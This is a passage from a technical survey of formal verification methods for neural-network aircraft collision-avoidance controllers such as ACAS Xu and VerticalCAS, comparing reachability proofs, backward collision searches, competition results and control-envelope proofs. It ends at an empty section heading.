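They then allowed each aircraft's turn rate to deviate by up to δ degrees per second and repeated the analysis for the lookup table. They also ran it for encounters that begin at equal altitude. The results table gives the horizontal separation, in feet, that they could guarantee.

| δ | Networks, any altitude | Lookup table, any altitude | Networks, equal altitude | Lookup table, equal altitude |
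|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1,000 | 781 | 2,601 | 2,756 |
| 0.1 | 819 | 410 | 2,545 | 1,789 |
| 0.2 | 475 | 280 | 2,438 | 1,778 |
| 0.3 | – | – | 993 | 541 |
| 0.4 | – | – | 922 | 485 |
| 0.5 | – | – | 820 | 460 |

Each value is a lower bound on the distance between the aircraft, so a value below 500 ft leaves safety undecided. The networks are proved safe in every case where the table is, and in several others. They may not actually keep the aircraft further apart than the table does, because the table's bounds may be looser.

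The method checks positions only once per second, a weakness that Clavière and colleagues criticised in the earlier work by Julian and Kochenderfer. This matters little here because the aircraft close at no more than 328 ft per second, so the separation can fall by at most 164 ft in the half second to the nearest check. Of the networks' guaranteed separations above 500 ft, the smallest is 819 ft, so the separation stays at or above 655 ft between checks. A larger limitation is that the proofs hold for only one pair of speeds, while the networks accept ownship speeds from 100 to 472 ft per second and intruder speeds up to 1,200 ft per second.

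The drone study also shows that single-step tests may reveal little about the closed loop. Irfan and colleagues tested 45 of the networks for local robustness, meaning the advisory stays the same throughout a region where the table gives only one advisory. In the sampled regions, the median network passed on 99.66% of the volume, but the worst passed on only 67%. The closed-loop proof still succeeded; one unsuitable advisory lasts a second, and at these speeds there is usually time to correct it.

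### Switching to a fallback controller

Clavière and colleagues suggest using their map of proved cells in flight. When an intruder appears, a monitor would look up the starting state and switch from the networks to a more robust controller if that state is undecided. If the fallback controller is also proved safe for all the undecided states, the combined system is safe from every starting state. Undecided states that are actually safe would only cause unnecessary switches.

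Such a fallback controller is hard to find, and Clavière and colleagues do not name one. For the exact head-on encounter at 8,000 ft, no fallback can work with the same turn rates and one-second delay. A fallback there would need sharper turns, a faster response or longer-range sensors.

The original lookup table is an obvious candidate for the other undecided states, but using it would give up the memory savings of the networks. The table also isn't necessarily easier to verify. In the drone study, Irfan and colleagues could usually guarantee less separation with the table than with the networks.

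Storing one bit for each of the smallest boxes takes about 1.6 MB, which is acceptable next to networks of less than 3 MB. However, the resulting map is valid only for speeds of exactly 700 and 600 ft per second, and no measured speed is exact. Dividing the usual speed ranges of both aircraft into intervals of 50 ft per second would give 462 combinations. At 12 days each, the computation would take about 15 years on the same machine, and the uncompressed map would need more than 700 MB. More processors would shorten the computation, but using speed intervals instead of exact speeds would also loosen the bounds and probably leave more states undecided.

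The monitor would also have to work within the limits of the proof. If the sensors first detect an intruder at 5,000 ft, the map does not cover the encounter, and the fallback controller would need a proof for this case too. When position measurements are uncertain, the monitor could select the networks only if every cell that might contain the intruder has a proof. The chosen controller would have to keep control for the whole encounter, because neither proof would cover a switch partway through.

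Safety Nets, the design that Christensen and colleagues study, also combines networks with a fallback, but it chooses between them for each box of inputs. A verification tool checks whether the network's possible advisories in a box agree with those of the lookup table, and the system keeps table entries for the boxes that fail. In an earlier version for horizontal manoeuvres, the networks took up more memory than the remaining table entries, so the fallback can be small. The check shows that the hybrid behaves like the table, but a closed-loop analysis is needed to determine whether the table prevents every collision.

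### Bounds estimated from simulations

Only some of these results are proofs in the sense of the soundness theorem, which requires guaranteed bounds on the aircraft's motion. NNV provides such bounds in the ten encounters. The linear function that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used with nnenum comes from simulations. They judged its accuracy by comparing the computed sets with simulated paths, and did not add a bound on the error. The guarantee nnenum provides in 172 seconds is therefore weaker than the one NNV provides in 39 hours. They attribute the difference in speed partly to this shortcut and partly to nnenum splitting sets only where necessary.

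They also say that only NNV computes the sets for all times between control steps. In the head-on encounter, the aircraft get 2,400 ft closer in each two-second period, more than twice the width of the collision circle. A verifier that checks only the control steps would need a separation of at least 1,700 ft at each step to rule out a collision between steps. The paper describes the separations as much greater than 500 ft but gives no minimum.

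NNV and nnenum disagreed on two encounters, the intruder tail chase and the head-on encounter. At one step of the head-on encounter, nnenum found only "clear of conflict", while NNV also found "weak right" for part of the set. To investigate, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran 1,000 random simulations of each encounter with both implementations. In the tail chase, the ownship's sideways position differed between the implementations by 243 ft on average and by up to about 1,100 ft. The average difference was 72 ft in the head-on encounter, and the difference was always less than one foot in the other eight encounters.

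Simulations involve no over-approximation, so the two programs must have been running slightly different systems. The researchers suspect that the programs used different numerical solvers or slightly different aircraft models. Near a decision boundary, a tiny difference can change the advisory. Both versions were safe, but at most one can exactly implement the intended model.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues use simulations differently. They combined Verse with nnenum and studied two scenarios in which the ownship starts anywhere on a 2,000 ft line and the intruder never turns. The aircraft start about 50,000 ft apart.

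| | Ownship's speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | Duration (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 148 | 579 | 96 | no tube crosses the intruder's path |
| Scenario 2 | 690 | 1,147 | 100 | about half of the tubes cross it |

A tube is the set of positions that the ownship can pass through over time. To compute one, Verse simulates the aircraft from random starting states and learns a discrepancy function from the results. This function bounds how far apart two runs can drift, given how far apart they start. Verse then widens a simulated run by this bound to form the tube.

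The learned function has a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, meaning that, with high probability, it holds for all but a small share of runs. If a proposed bound fails for 1% of all pairs of runs, the chance that 500 random pairs all satisfy it is only about 0.7%, so the test would almost certainly expose the bad bound. But if the bound fails for one pair in 10,000, that chance rises to 95%. The tube could therefore miss a rare run that contains a collision. The result for the first scenario is strong statistical evidence of safety, whereas a sound enclosure would rule out every collision in the model.

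A guaranteed bound is easy to find for this plant. Two aircraft with the same speed v and turn rate keep a constant difference in heading, δ, so the distance between them grows by at most v·δ per second. Replacing the learned function with this formula would remove the statistical element from the aircraft's motion. However, the study also adds normally distributed noise to the measured position. This noise has no upper limit, so no bounded set can include every possible measurement.

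The second scenario does not show that the networks are unsafe, because a tube that crosses the intruder's path may do so long before or after the intruder is there. If both aircraft flew straight, they would be closest after about 107 seconds, seven seconds after the computation ends. Puthumanaillam and colleagues speak only of a potential for unsafe encounters. The first scenario does not show that the networks are safe either, because a tube could stay clear of the path and still pass within 500 ft of the intruder. Checking the distance between the two aircraft at each moment would settle both cases, apart from the statistical uncertainty.

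### Switching classifiers in the ARCH competitions

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that verify control loops, including loops with neural networks. All participants use the same systems and starting sets, which the separate aircraft studies do not. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with five tools, including NNV, and 12 benchmarks. The results were similar to the previous year's.

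*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results on the same 12 benchmarks for four tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. NNV no longer took part. Some computations became faster, but the list of solved problems hardly changed.

The only benchmark whose controller switches between classifiers uses VerticalCAS, the simplified system with climb and descent advisories. VerticalCAS has nine advisories and one network for each previous advisory, and it issues the advisory with the highest score. Each network has three inputs and five hidden layers of 20 nodes. The ownship starts 129 to 133 ft above the intruder and is descending at one of four speeds. At each of the next ten one-second steps, the two aircraft must be more than 100 ft apart in altitude.

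The pilot can follow most advisories with any of three accelerations. The original task is to prove safety for all of these choices, but no tool did so. Each run fixed the choice in advance, either to the middle acceleration or to the one that brings the aircraft closest together. CORA and CROWN-Reach used both rules, JuliaReach used only the first, and immrax has no result for this benchmark. Where several tools analyzed the same case, their results agreed.

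| Initial descent (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved safe | proved safe |
| 22.5 | proved safe | violation found |
| 25.5 | violation found | violation found |
| 28.5 | violation found | violation found |

Every computation took less than half a second, but the benchmark hardly tests how a reachability tree branches. The starting set is only 4 ft wide in one variable, and Sasaki and colleagues report that CROWN-Reach confirmed at each step that only one advisory was possible. So its tree had a single branch. CORA and JuliaReach do not support this kind of controller, so their developers wrote special programs for it.

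Fixing the acceleration also weakens the proofs. The "worst" rule chooses the acceleration that is worst for the next second. A different acceleration might lead to another advisory, and so to another network, with a worse result several seconds later. The proof for a descent of 19.5 ft per second therefore does not cover every acceleration a pilot might choose.

No sequence of advisories could have prevented four of the five violations. The strongest upward acceleration in the model is a third of gravity, about 10.7 ft per second squared. An ownship that descends at 28.5 ft per second and accelerates upward at this rate from the beginning still loses 35.5 ft of altitude in two seconds, but it starts at most 33 ft above the limit. At 25.5 ft per second it loses 29.5 ft, which is too much if it starts 129 ft above the intruder. The fifth violation, at 22.5 ft per second, depends on the advisories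 and on how the pilot follows them. Even this violation is not a collision, because the aircraft still have at least 15 seconds before they meet horizontally.

The 12 systems do not include the ten ACAS Xu encounters that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed as a closed-loop benchmark. The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe includes the 45 ACAS Xu networks but checks each one in isolation. As of 2026, neither competition has tested whether a tool can follow these networks through an encounter in which several advisories are possible at each step.

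## Searching for real collisions

When a tree ends without a proof, engineers can build a finer tree and hope that the unsafe branch disappears, or look for a starting state from which the real controller causes a collision. One such state refutes the claim that all starting states are safe.

Refinement alone cannot decide every box when real collisions exist. Clavière and colleagues had about 1.2 million undecided boxes left, and splitting them again would require almost ten million new trees. Some of those trees could never succeed, because their boxes would include the head-on start from which a collision is unavoidable. Exact tools also have limits. In a later comparison, Clavière and colleagues found that at least one tool could solve 97.3% of 225 verification problems, but the exact tool among them, VENMAS, accepts only linear plants and could not handle ACAS Xu.

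### Random simulation

The simplest search picks a random state from an undecided box, runs the real networks from there and measures the distance between the aircraft. The state must also belong to the real initial set. In the aircraft study, boxes also contain positions off the sensor circle, and a collision from one of those would not count.

A collision found this way is a real failure of the model, but runs without a collision are much weaker evidence of safety. If n independent random runs from a box all stay safe, we can say with 95% confidence that less than about 3/n of the box leads to a collision. After a thousand safe runs, that bound is still about 0.3%. The dangerous states may form a thin sliver along a decision boundary, which random points easily miss.

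A search can also choose each new starting state near the one that has come closest to a collision so far. This helps as long as the separation changes smoothly with the starting state, but the separation can jump at a decision boundary.

### Backward steps on a grid

Bak and Tran search backward. They begin with all states in which the aircraft are already too close and compute, one second at a time, which states could have led there. They stop when they reach a valid starting state or find no more predecessors.

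This requires knowing which states trigger a given command, and that is hard to compute for the original networks. Bak and Tran avoid this difficulty by rounding the state before the network runs. They divide the state space into a grid, using the relative position in two directions, the ownship's heading and the two speeds. All states in a cell give the network the same input, so one run gives the command for the whole cell. The network's calculations do not change, and the aircraft still move from their exact positions.

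The program also computes the motion exactly. It represents each aircraft's velocity by two components, v_x and v_y, instead of a speed and a heading. While the ownship turns at a constant rate c, in radians per second, its components obey v_x′ = −c·v_y and v_y′ = c·v_x. These equations are linear, so a single matrix maps every state back by one second, and multiplying a star set by that matrix adds no error. The uncertain heading causes an error only once, when the program converts ranges of speed and heading into velocity components. The resulting region has curved edges, and Bak and Tran enclose it in a five-sided polygon. For a heading range of 1.5 degrees at 1,200 ft per second, the polygon extends past the region by only about 0.1 ft per second.

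Only relative positions matter, so the search can place the intruder at the origin, flying due east, at the moment of the collision. It covers the 500 ft circle with grid cells for the ownship's position. It combines these with every range of heading and speed, every possible last command and two vertical cases. In one case the aircraft stay at the same altitude, and in the other they have just lost their vertical separation. Each combination is the root of a backward tree. For a set S that the aircraft reached under command u, the search works like this:

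```
search(S, u, τ):
    P  = the states of S one second earlier, under u
    τ' = τ, or τ + 1 if the aircraft were losing vertical separation

    for each command w:              # the command before u
        kept = grid cells in P where the network for (w, τ') chooses u
        if a kept cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 ft:
            return "unsafe"
        if kept contains every cell in P:
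            search(P, w, τ')
        else:
            for each cell q in kept:
                search(the part of P in q, w, τ')
        if any of these searches returns "unsafe":
            return "unsafe"

    return "safe"
```

The networks' range ends at 60,760 ft. Beyond that distance, the system always issues "clear of conflict", so a state there is a valid start for an encounter.

Cutting P into single cells can produce more pieces than necessary. Bak and Tran draw a set that meets nine cells, one of which gives the wrong command. Their program continues with eight pieces, although three convex ones would be enough. In *CAREER*, a project that started in August 2023, Bak plans to investigate decision diagrams that can represent non-convex sets.

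The vehicle approaching the wall illustrates the search. Suppose commands take effect at once, positions below 2.2 are unsafe and grid cells are 0.2 wide. The vehicle can enter the unsafe zone only by advancing, so it reaches the cell between 2 and 2.2 from the cell between 3 and 3.2. At the centre of that cell, 3.1, network A outputs "advance" and network H outputs "hold". Only A gives the required command, so the previous command was also "advance", and the vehicle came from the cell between 4 and 4.2.

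At 4.1 both networks choose "advance", so the backward tree branches. If the previous command was "hold", the vehicle was also between 4 and 4.2 one period earlier, but neither network chooses "hold" there, so this branch ends. If the previous command was "advance", the vehicle came from between 5 and 5.2, where network A also chooses "advance". These positions lie in the initial interval from 4.5 to 5.5, so the search returns "unsafe". Without rounding, a vehicle that starts at 5.1 stops at 2.1, which confirms the failure.

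In a forward tree, a node's command determines which network runs. In a backward tree, it determines how the aircraft moved, but the network that issued it depends on the previous command, which could be any of the five. Even a single exact state can therefore have up to five real predecessors, although it has only one successor. The number of branches need not grow without end, because each combination of plant state and previous command has exactly one successor and the motion preserves volume. A state therefore has one predecessor on average, with some states having several and others none.

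### Sound and complete for the rounded system

If every backward tree ends without reaching a valid start, the rounded system is safe at every sampling instant. If an encounter did end in a collision, its last state would lie in one of the root sets. The state one second earlier would lie in a kept cell, because the network did output the required command there, and the same holds for each second before that. The search would therefore have followed the encounter back to its start and returned "unsafe". In theory, a backward path could continue forever without reaching a valid start, but Bak and Tran did not observe this.

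A proof that the rounded system is safe does not apply to the original networks. Suppose the cells in the wall example are 0.4 wide. Positions from 2.8 to 3.2 then share the centre 3.0, where network A chooses "hold". The rounded vehicle never gets below 2.2, so the search proves it safe. But the original vehicle stops at 2.1 if it starts at 5.1.

When the search returns "unsafe", Bak and Tran take a state from the middle of the dangerous starting set and run the original networks from it. If no collision follows, they halve one of the grid sizes and search again. By their completeness theorem, this process ends either with a real collision in the original system or with a proof that a rounded version is safe.

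The main part of the proof assumes that all the starting states in some small ball follow the same commands to a collision. Each second of motion is an invertible linear map, so the ball arrives in the collision circle as an ellipsoid with nonzero volume, and a fine enough grid has a cell inside it. For collisions without such a ball around them, the proof relies on the limited precision of computer numbers, which is of little practical help. The theorem is also weaker than a usual completeness result, because an unsafe original system can have a safe rounded version, as happens with the 0.4 grid, and the process would then stop without finding the collision.

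### Four collisions

To cover the full range of speeds and headings, Bak and Tran started with cells measuring 500 ft in position, 100 ft per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. Four position cells cover the collision circle. Combining these with 11 speed ranges for the ownship, 12 for the intruder, 240 heading ranges, five last commands and two vertical cases gives 1,267,200 root sets. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred without rounding.

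They describe four collisions in detail, two from this first search and two from later searches over narrower speed ranges. The last column below, calculated from the starting positions and speeds, shows what the smallest horizontal distance would have been if the ownship had never turned.

| Encounter | Ownship's speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | Starting distance (ft) | Time to collision (s) | Closest approach without turning (ft) |
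|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early turn | 140.4 | 1,113.2 | 62,001 | 58 | 493 |
| Tail chase | 114.3 | 1,100.3 | 61,462 | 61 | 4,260 |
| Fast ownship | 964.1 | 1,198.4 | 61,019 | 75 | 4,740 |
| Slow intruder | 110.8 | 390.1 | 60,960 | about 159 | 75 |

In the tail chase, the intruder comes from behind on the left and would cross behind the ownship, passing well to its right. The networks command a right turn, which takes the ownship into the intruder's path, and the aircraft end up 254 ft apart. Bak and Tran use this case to criticise the usual way of judging such systems, which is to compare the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the system. A system can reduce that number and still cause collisions that would not have happened otherwise.

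The fast ownship also collides because it turns. In straight flight, the aircraft would be about 56,000 ft apart horizontally when they lose vertical separation. Instead, the ownship turns right for 70 seconds until it is flying in nearly the same direction as the intruder, and they are 498.5 ft apart horizontally when they lose vertical separation. This is only 1.5 ft inside the limit, so a slightly different simulation might not count it as a collision.

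In the early-turn encounter, the networks command a right turn at the first sample after the intruder comes into range, but the collision still happens. Bak and Tran suggest extending the networks' range so that the turn can begin sooner, or adding a command that forbids turning. The starting data support the second idea, because one second of weak right turn followed by straight flight would have left about 575 ft between the aircraft. The networks instead kept commanding a right turn until the end, through 102 degrees in total, and the aircraft came within 309 ft of each other.

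Bak and Tran think the collision in the slow-intruder case was probably caused by a jump in the bearing that the networks receive as input. When the intruder crosses directly behind the ownship, its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the input range. At that moment, the command changes from weak left to strong right.

### Speeds at which the rounded system is safe

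Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran repeated the search with ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft per second. With cells of 250 ft, 50 ft per second and 1.5 degrees, they proved the rounded system safe for all intruder speeds up to 1,200 ft per second. The proof covered 3.7 million root sets and took about 32 minutes. For ownship speeds from 950 to 1,000 ft per second, the rounded system was safe at equal altitude, but the search found the fast-ownship collision in the other vertical case.

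The model makes safety easier to achieve by assuming that the intruder flies straight at constant speed and that the ownship keeps its speed, receives perfect measurements and follows every advisory exactly and immediately. These assumptions weaken the proof, because real aircraft do not meet them, but they make the collisions in these four encounters more informative, because only the networks' choices could have caused them. In the large simulations that Julian and colleagues ran, sensor errors could also have caused some of the near mid-air collisions.

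The search checks for collisions only once per second. This does not affect the four collisions, but the proof of safety could miss a crossing between two checks. To catch every such crossing at all speeds in the range, the search could start from a circle with a radius of 1,700 ft, which has almost twelve times the area of the original. Bak and Tran say their method could be extended to continuous time by enlarging the sets, but they did not do so.

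The proof would apply directly to an aircraft whose controller included the rounding step. Such a controller behaves like a large lookup table without storing one, and the proof works for networks of any size because it only requires running them. But the grid limits the number of state variables, because halving all the cell sizes multiplies the number of root sets by 32 for the aircraft, and each additional variable would double that factor.

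Julian and Kochenderfer needed 227 processor hours to prove the simpler HorizontalCAS networks safe with a forward method, for an ownship at 200 ft per second and an intruder at 185. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran used rounding to prove the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in 60.6 seconds on 128 virtual processors, which is at most about 2.2 processor hours, or roughly a hundredth as much. But the forward method can also allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot delay, and unlike rounding, it does not change the controller.

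### How often random runs find a collision

Bak and Tran also ran 150 million random simulations for each vertical case, over the full range of speeds and headings. At equal altitude, about one run in 88,000 ended in a collision. In all of them, the intruder flew at 927.6 ft per second or more and the ownship at 452.3 or less. The backward search found level collisions well outside these limits, including the one with an intruder at 390.1 ft per second and another with an ownship at 881.6. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, about one run in 21 million ended in a collision.

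*Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) turned the problem into eight benchmarks of increasing difficulty. The intruder starts between 60,760 and 63,160 ft away and flies straight. Each benchmark varies some quantities over their whole range and fixes the others. The table gives the number of collisions in one million random runs of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Quantities that vary | Equal altitude | Different altitudes |
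|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | position | 2,333 | 0 |
| T2 | both speeds | 5,963 | 0 |
| T3 | intruder's heading | 2,258 | 0 |
| T4 | position, heading | 687 | 3 |
| T5 | position, intruder's speed | 258 | 5 |
| T6 | both speeds, heading | 22 | 0 |
| T7 | position, both speeds | 4 | 0 |
| T8 | all of these | 8 | 0 |

Every equal-altitude version contains collisions, so no sound verifier can prove any of them safe, and these versions are useful only for testing how well a tool finds failures. A zero in the last column does not show that a version is safe. The different-altitude version of T8 is also unsafe, because the fast-ownship collision begins within its limits. At the rate that Bak and Tran measured, a million runs would find no such collision about 95% of the time.

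Collisions are far more common when the intruder turns. With both aircraft at the same altitude and all other quantities varying, Sheikhi and Bak counted 411 to 599 collisions per million runs for an intruder that turned at a constant rate, compared with 8 for one that flew straight. Some of these collisions may be unavoidable, because a fast intruder can turn towards a slow ownship. The benchmarks also include a detailed F-16 model and variants for sensor noise and delayed commands, but all the published collision counts come from the simple aircraft model.

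### Proofs and collisions for the same networks

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proved the five equal-altitude networks safe in ten encounters, but the same networks cause three of the four collisions. The results are compatible because each proof covers one limited set of starting states, and all the collisions begin outside those sets.

| | Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | Clavière and colleagues | Bak and Tran |
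|---|---|---|---|
| Result | ten encounters proved safe | 90.3% of starting states proved safe | four collisions |
| Starting distance (ft) | 43,736 to 120,000 | 8,000 | 60,960 to 62,001 |
| Starts covered | ten rectangles, one heading each | full circle, all inward headings | all directions and headings |
| Speeds | one exact pair per encounter | one exact pair | full range |
| Control period | 2 s | 1 s, with a delay of one period | 1 s, without delay |
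| Aircraft motion | nonlinear equations, or a linear approximation from simulations | nonlinear equations, enclosed in boxes | exact linear solution for each second |

The four collisions do not contradict the ten encounters, because no collision has the same pair of speeds as any encounter. The ten encounters also do not include the most dangerous combinations of speeds. Only two of them have an intruder as fast as in the random level collisions, and in those two the ownship flies at 954.6 and 1,145.9 ft per second. At both of these speeds, Bak and Tran's rounded system is also safe at equal altitude.

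When an intruder comes from behind on the left, a right turn can prevent a collision or cause one, depending on the intruder's speed and course. In the encounter that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proved safe, the intruder flies about three times as fast as the ownship and is on a collision course, and the ownship escapes by turning right. In the tail chase, the intruder flies almost ten times as fast as the ownship and would have missed it, but a right turn causes the collision.

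The control period also matters. With two seconds between runs, a weak turn changes the heading by at least three degrees before the next network can correct it. Neither study tried the four collision starts with the longer period, which might remove some of those collisions and create new ones. The difference in plant models probably matters less, because both studies describe the same idealised turns at constant speed. Small numerical differences can still matter, though, as they probably did for NNV and nnenum.

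Clavière and colleagues' proofs cover encounters that begin with the aircraft much closer together. In Bak and Tran's model, even the fastest head-on encounter leaves 25 seconds between the intruder coming into range and a collision, and the four collisions took about a minute or longer.

The four starting states can also test forward verifiers. With the same one-second period and immediate commands, any tree that starts from a set containing one of these states must include the collision. A tool that reported such a set as safe would have an error in its program or in its model of the aircraft.

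## Proofs that do not unroll a tree

A reachability tree follows every possible sequence of commands, so it grows with each step and has to stop at some time limit. Two other methods can prove safety without a time limit. One divides the state space into a fixed set of cells, which turns the tree into a finite graph. The other proves in advance which commands are safe in which states, then checks only that the networks choose those commands. Both methods may reject networks that never cause a collision.

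### A finite graph of cells

Before following any encounter, Julian and Kochenderfer use ReluVal to find every advisory each network could issue in each cell. For each advisory, they compute a region containing every position the aircraft could reach one second later and mark every cell that overlaps this region. Each network corresponds to a previous advisory, so each node of the graph pairs a cell with an advisory.

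When two branches of a tree reach the same states, the verifier expands both, but in the graph they lead to the same node. For VerticalCAS, 653,600 cells and nine advisories give at most 5.9 million nodes, however long the encounter lasts, whereas a tree with nine commands could have about 10³⁸ leaves after 40 steps.

The set of nodes reached at one step determines the set reached at the next. If two successive sets are equal, all later sets are equal too, and if none of the sets contains a collision, the system is safe for all time. The sets must eventually repeat because there are only finitely many nodes, but they may repeat in a cycle of several steps. In the wall example, the tree repeats the same "hold" node at every later step, while a graph needs only one arrow from that node back to itself.

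The drawback is that the program rounds every set up to whole cells. Suppose the cells in the wall example are 0.4 wide and a vehicle advances from the cell between 5.2 and 5.6. It arrives between 4.2 and 4.6, which overlaps two cells, so the program continues with everything from 4.0 to 4.8. One step later it has three cells, from 2.8 to 4.0, although the real set is still 0.4 wide.

Arrows from a cell to itself help a safety proof but can block a proof that the system reaches a goal. In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. If a cell leads back to itself, the program cannot rule out that the car stays there forever. Julian and Kochenderfer split such cells until they had 341,523 cells, then proved that the car reaches the top from every starting state.

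### Results for two notional systems

In the VerticalCAS study, the intruder flies level, and τ is the number of seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Running 52.5 million queries in ReluVal took 5.54 processor hours. The proof assumes a certain vertical acceleration for each advisory, such as 12.2 ft/s² for an ordinary climb. Julian and Kochenderfer then let the pilot deviate from this acceleration by up to δ.

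| δ (ft/s²) | Guaranteed vertical separation at τ = 0 (ft) | Guaranteed separation in the final, unchanging set (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 | 530 |
| 3 | 200 | 510 |
| 4 | 113 | 420 |
| 5 | 101 | 420 |
| 6 | 12 | no proof |

The final set matters because the intruder may fly alongside the ownship at the same speed, in which case the aircraft need vertical separation indefinitely. With δ = 0, the sets stop changing 29 seconds after τ reaches zero.

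Collisions become reachable in the graph when the pilot can react up to three seconds late. If the intruder is just above, the networks advise a descent, but the pilot may still be following an older advisory to climb. Once the ownship has passed the intruder's altitude, the networks reverse their advice, and the pilot is late again. A rule forbidding a second reversal removed these collisions. To model the delay, the program stores the last three advisories, instead of one, with each cell.

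The analysis of HorizontalCAS, the system with turn advisories, required 74.1 million cells and 14.8 billion queries. It guaranteed a separation of 1,046 ft for all time, but even small deviations in the turn rates made a collision reachable. Networks trained to alert more readily could tolerate deviations of 0.2 degrees per second, but they also alerted more often. With position errors of up to 5% of the distance, ReluVal took about a hundred times as long and the proof failed. Many cells then allowed both strong left and strong right after any previous advisory, so the graph contained paths on which the ownship keeps reversing its turn until it collides.

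The proof also failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed. Rounding up to whole cells lets the intruder gain a little ground it could not gain in reality, and without a time limit these gains can add up to a collision.

The gap between checks that Clavière and colleagues criticise does not invalidate the HorizontalCAS result for exact turn rates, because the aircraft close at no more than 385 ft per second and so stay at least 850 ft apart between checks. It does affect two of the VerticalCAS results. The cells include vertical speeds of up to 2,500 ft per minute, so the separation can shrink by 21 ft in half a second. The guarantees of 113 and 101 ft therefore do not rule out a brief drop below 100 ft.

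Clavière and colleagues also object that the method explores states the system never reaches. This mainly adds computing time. In return, the advisories for each cell do not depend on where an encounter begins or how the pilot responds, so Julian and Kochenderfer could reuse them for every value of δ.

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) combines the possible advisories in each cell with probabilities for the aircraft's motion and treats the whole loop as a Markov decision process. This gives a probabilistic guarantee, which is more informative than a yes-or-no answer when a collision is possible but extremely unlikely.

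### Permitted commands

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, analyze the physics separately from the network. They start from a control envelope, a rule for which commands are permitted in each state. A theorem prover shows that any controller that obeys the rule is safe for all time, and a network verifier checks whether the network obeys it.

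The wall example needs only a short rule. Distances of 1 or less count as unsafe. The rule always permits "hold". It permits "advance" at distances greater than 2 if the vehicle is holding, and greater than 3 if it is advancing, because an advancing vehicle will move one more unit before the new command takes effect.

Under this rule, an advancing vehicle always starts its period beyond 2, and a holding vehicle is always beyond 1. This holds at the start, where the vehicle advances from at least 4.5. If it holds at one sample, it also holds at the next:

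- An advancing vehicle beyond 2 ends the period beyond 1, where it may hold. It may advance again only if it started beyond 3, in which case it is now beyond 2.
- A holding vehicle stays where it is, beyond 1, and may advance only if it is beyond 2.

Such a condition, which every permitted step preserves, is called an invariant. Each network now needs one check. Network A, which runs after "advance", must not choose "advance" between 2 and 3, and it chooses "advance" only beyond 3. Network H, which runs after "hold", must not choose "advance" between 1 and 2, and it chooses "advance" only beyond 4. Both pass, so the vehicle never reaches 1. The tree could not prove this limit however finely the verifier split the starting positions.

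The same argument works for any controller with a selection rule. Let I be a set of pairs (s, u) of a plant state and the command in force. The system is safe for all time if:

1. every initial pair is in I
2. from any pair in I, every permitted command keeps the plant safe during the period and leads to another pair in I
3. for every pair (s, u) in I, the network λ(u) chooses a permitted command at s.

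By induction, every run stays in I, so I already contains every state in which each network can be used. Building a tree would require following all earlier commands to find those states. For each command u, the verifier searches once for a state s with (s, u) in I where λ(u) chooses a forbidden command. If it finds none, that network needs no further analysis, whatever the earlier commands or the number of later steps.

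Teuber and colleagues use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove the second condition in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that include differential equations. The proof covers every instant of a period, so it avoids the gap that Clavière and colleagues criticised. But someone has to find a suitable invariant and rule, which is much harder for aircraft than for a vehicle in front of a wall.

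### Aircraft, cars and a Zeppelin

For aircraft, the rule involves curved boundaries and many combinations of conditions, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues' tool N3V therefore divides the inputs into pieces, replaces the curves with straight segments, and uses nnenum to look for forbidden commands. The network is a single linear function in a region around each forbidden command nnenum finds, so an arithmetic solver can test the original curved conditions there. This removes false alarms without losing real violations, which makes the check complete as well as sound.

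The N3V analysis of VerticalCAS networks, which have 270 ReLU nodes each, uses a rule from an earlier proof about ACAS X by Jeannin and colleagues. It covers intruders in level flight up to 8,000 ft above or below the ownship, with τ between 6 and 40 seconds.

| Previous advisory | Result | Time (hours) | Regions with forbidden advisories |
|---|---|---|---|
| do not climb | passed | 0.35 | 0 |
| do not descend | passed | 0.28 | 0 |
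| descend at 1,500 ft/min | failed | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| climb at 1,500 ft/min | failed | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | failed | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | failed | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | failed | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | failed | 4.45 | 7,846 |

N3V took longer on the failed networks mainly because it listed every region with a violation. It found the first violation after 2 to 83 minutes. In one example, the network switches from a climb advisory to a strong descent, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. For intruders that climb or descend, a partial search found violations even in the two networks that had passed.

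The two passes are not a proof for a whole encounter, because induction requires every network that might run to pass. After "do not climb", the controller can issue an advisory that switches to a network that failed. Teuber and colleagues also left out "clear of conflict" advisories.

In a second case study, one car follows another. About 3% of the inputs to a network with 256 ReLU nodes led to forbidden accelerations, some of which caused crashes. Teuber and colleagues trained the network further, starting more of the training runs in the regions that N3V had found. After two rounds, N3V took 124 seconds to prove the network safe for a trip of any length, except when the cars are very close together, where an emergency brake could take over. The forward tool NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving, starting from 0.009% of the states.

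They also trained a network to steer a Zeppelin around obstacles in turbulent wind. The Zeppelin did not crash in 30,000 simulated time steps, but N3V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. Testing had missed them because the dangerous sequences of gusts were so rare in the simulated random wind.

### What a failed check means

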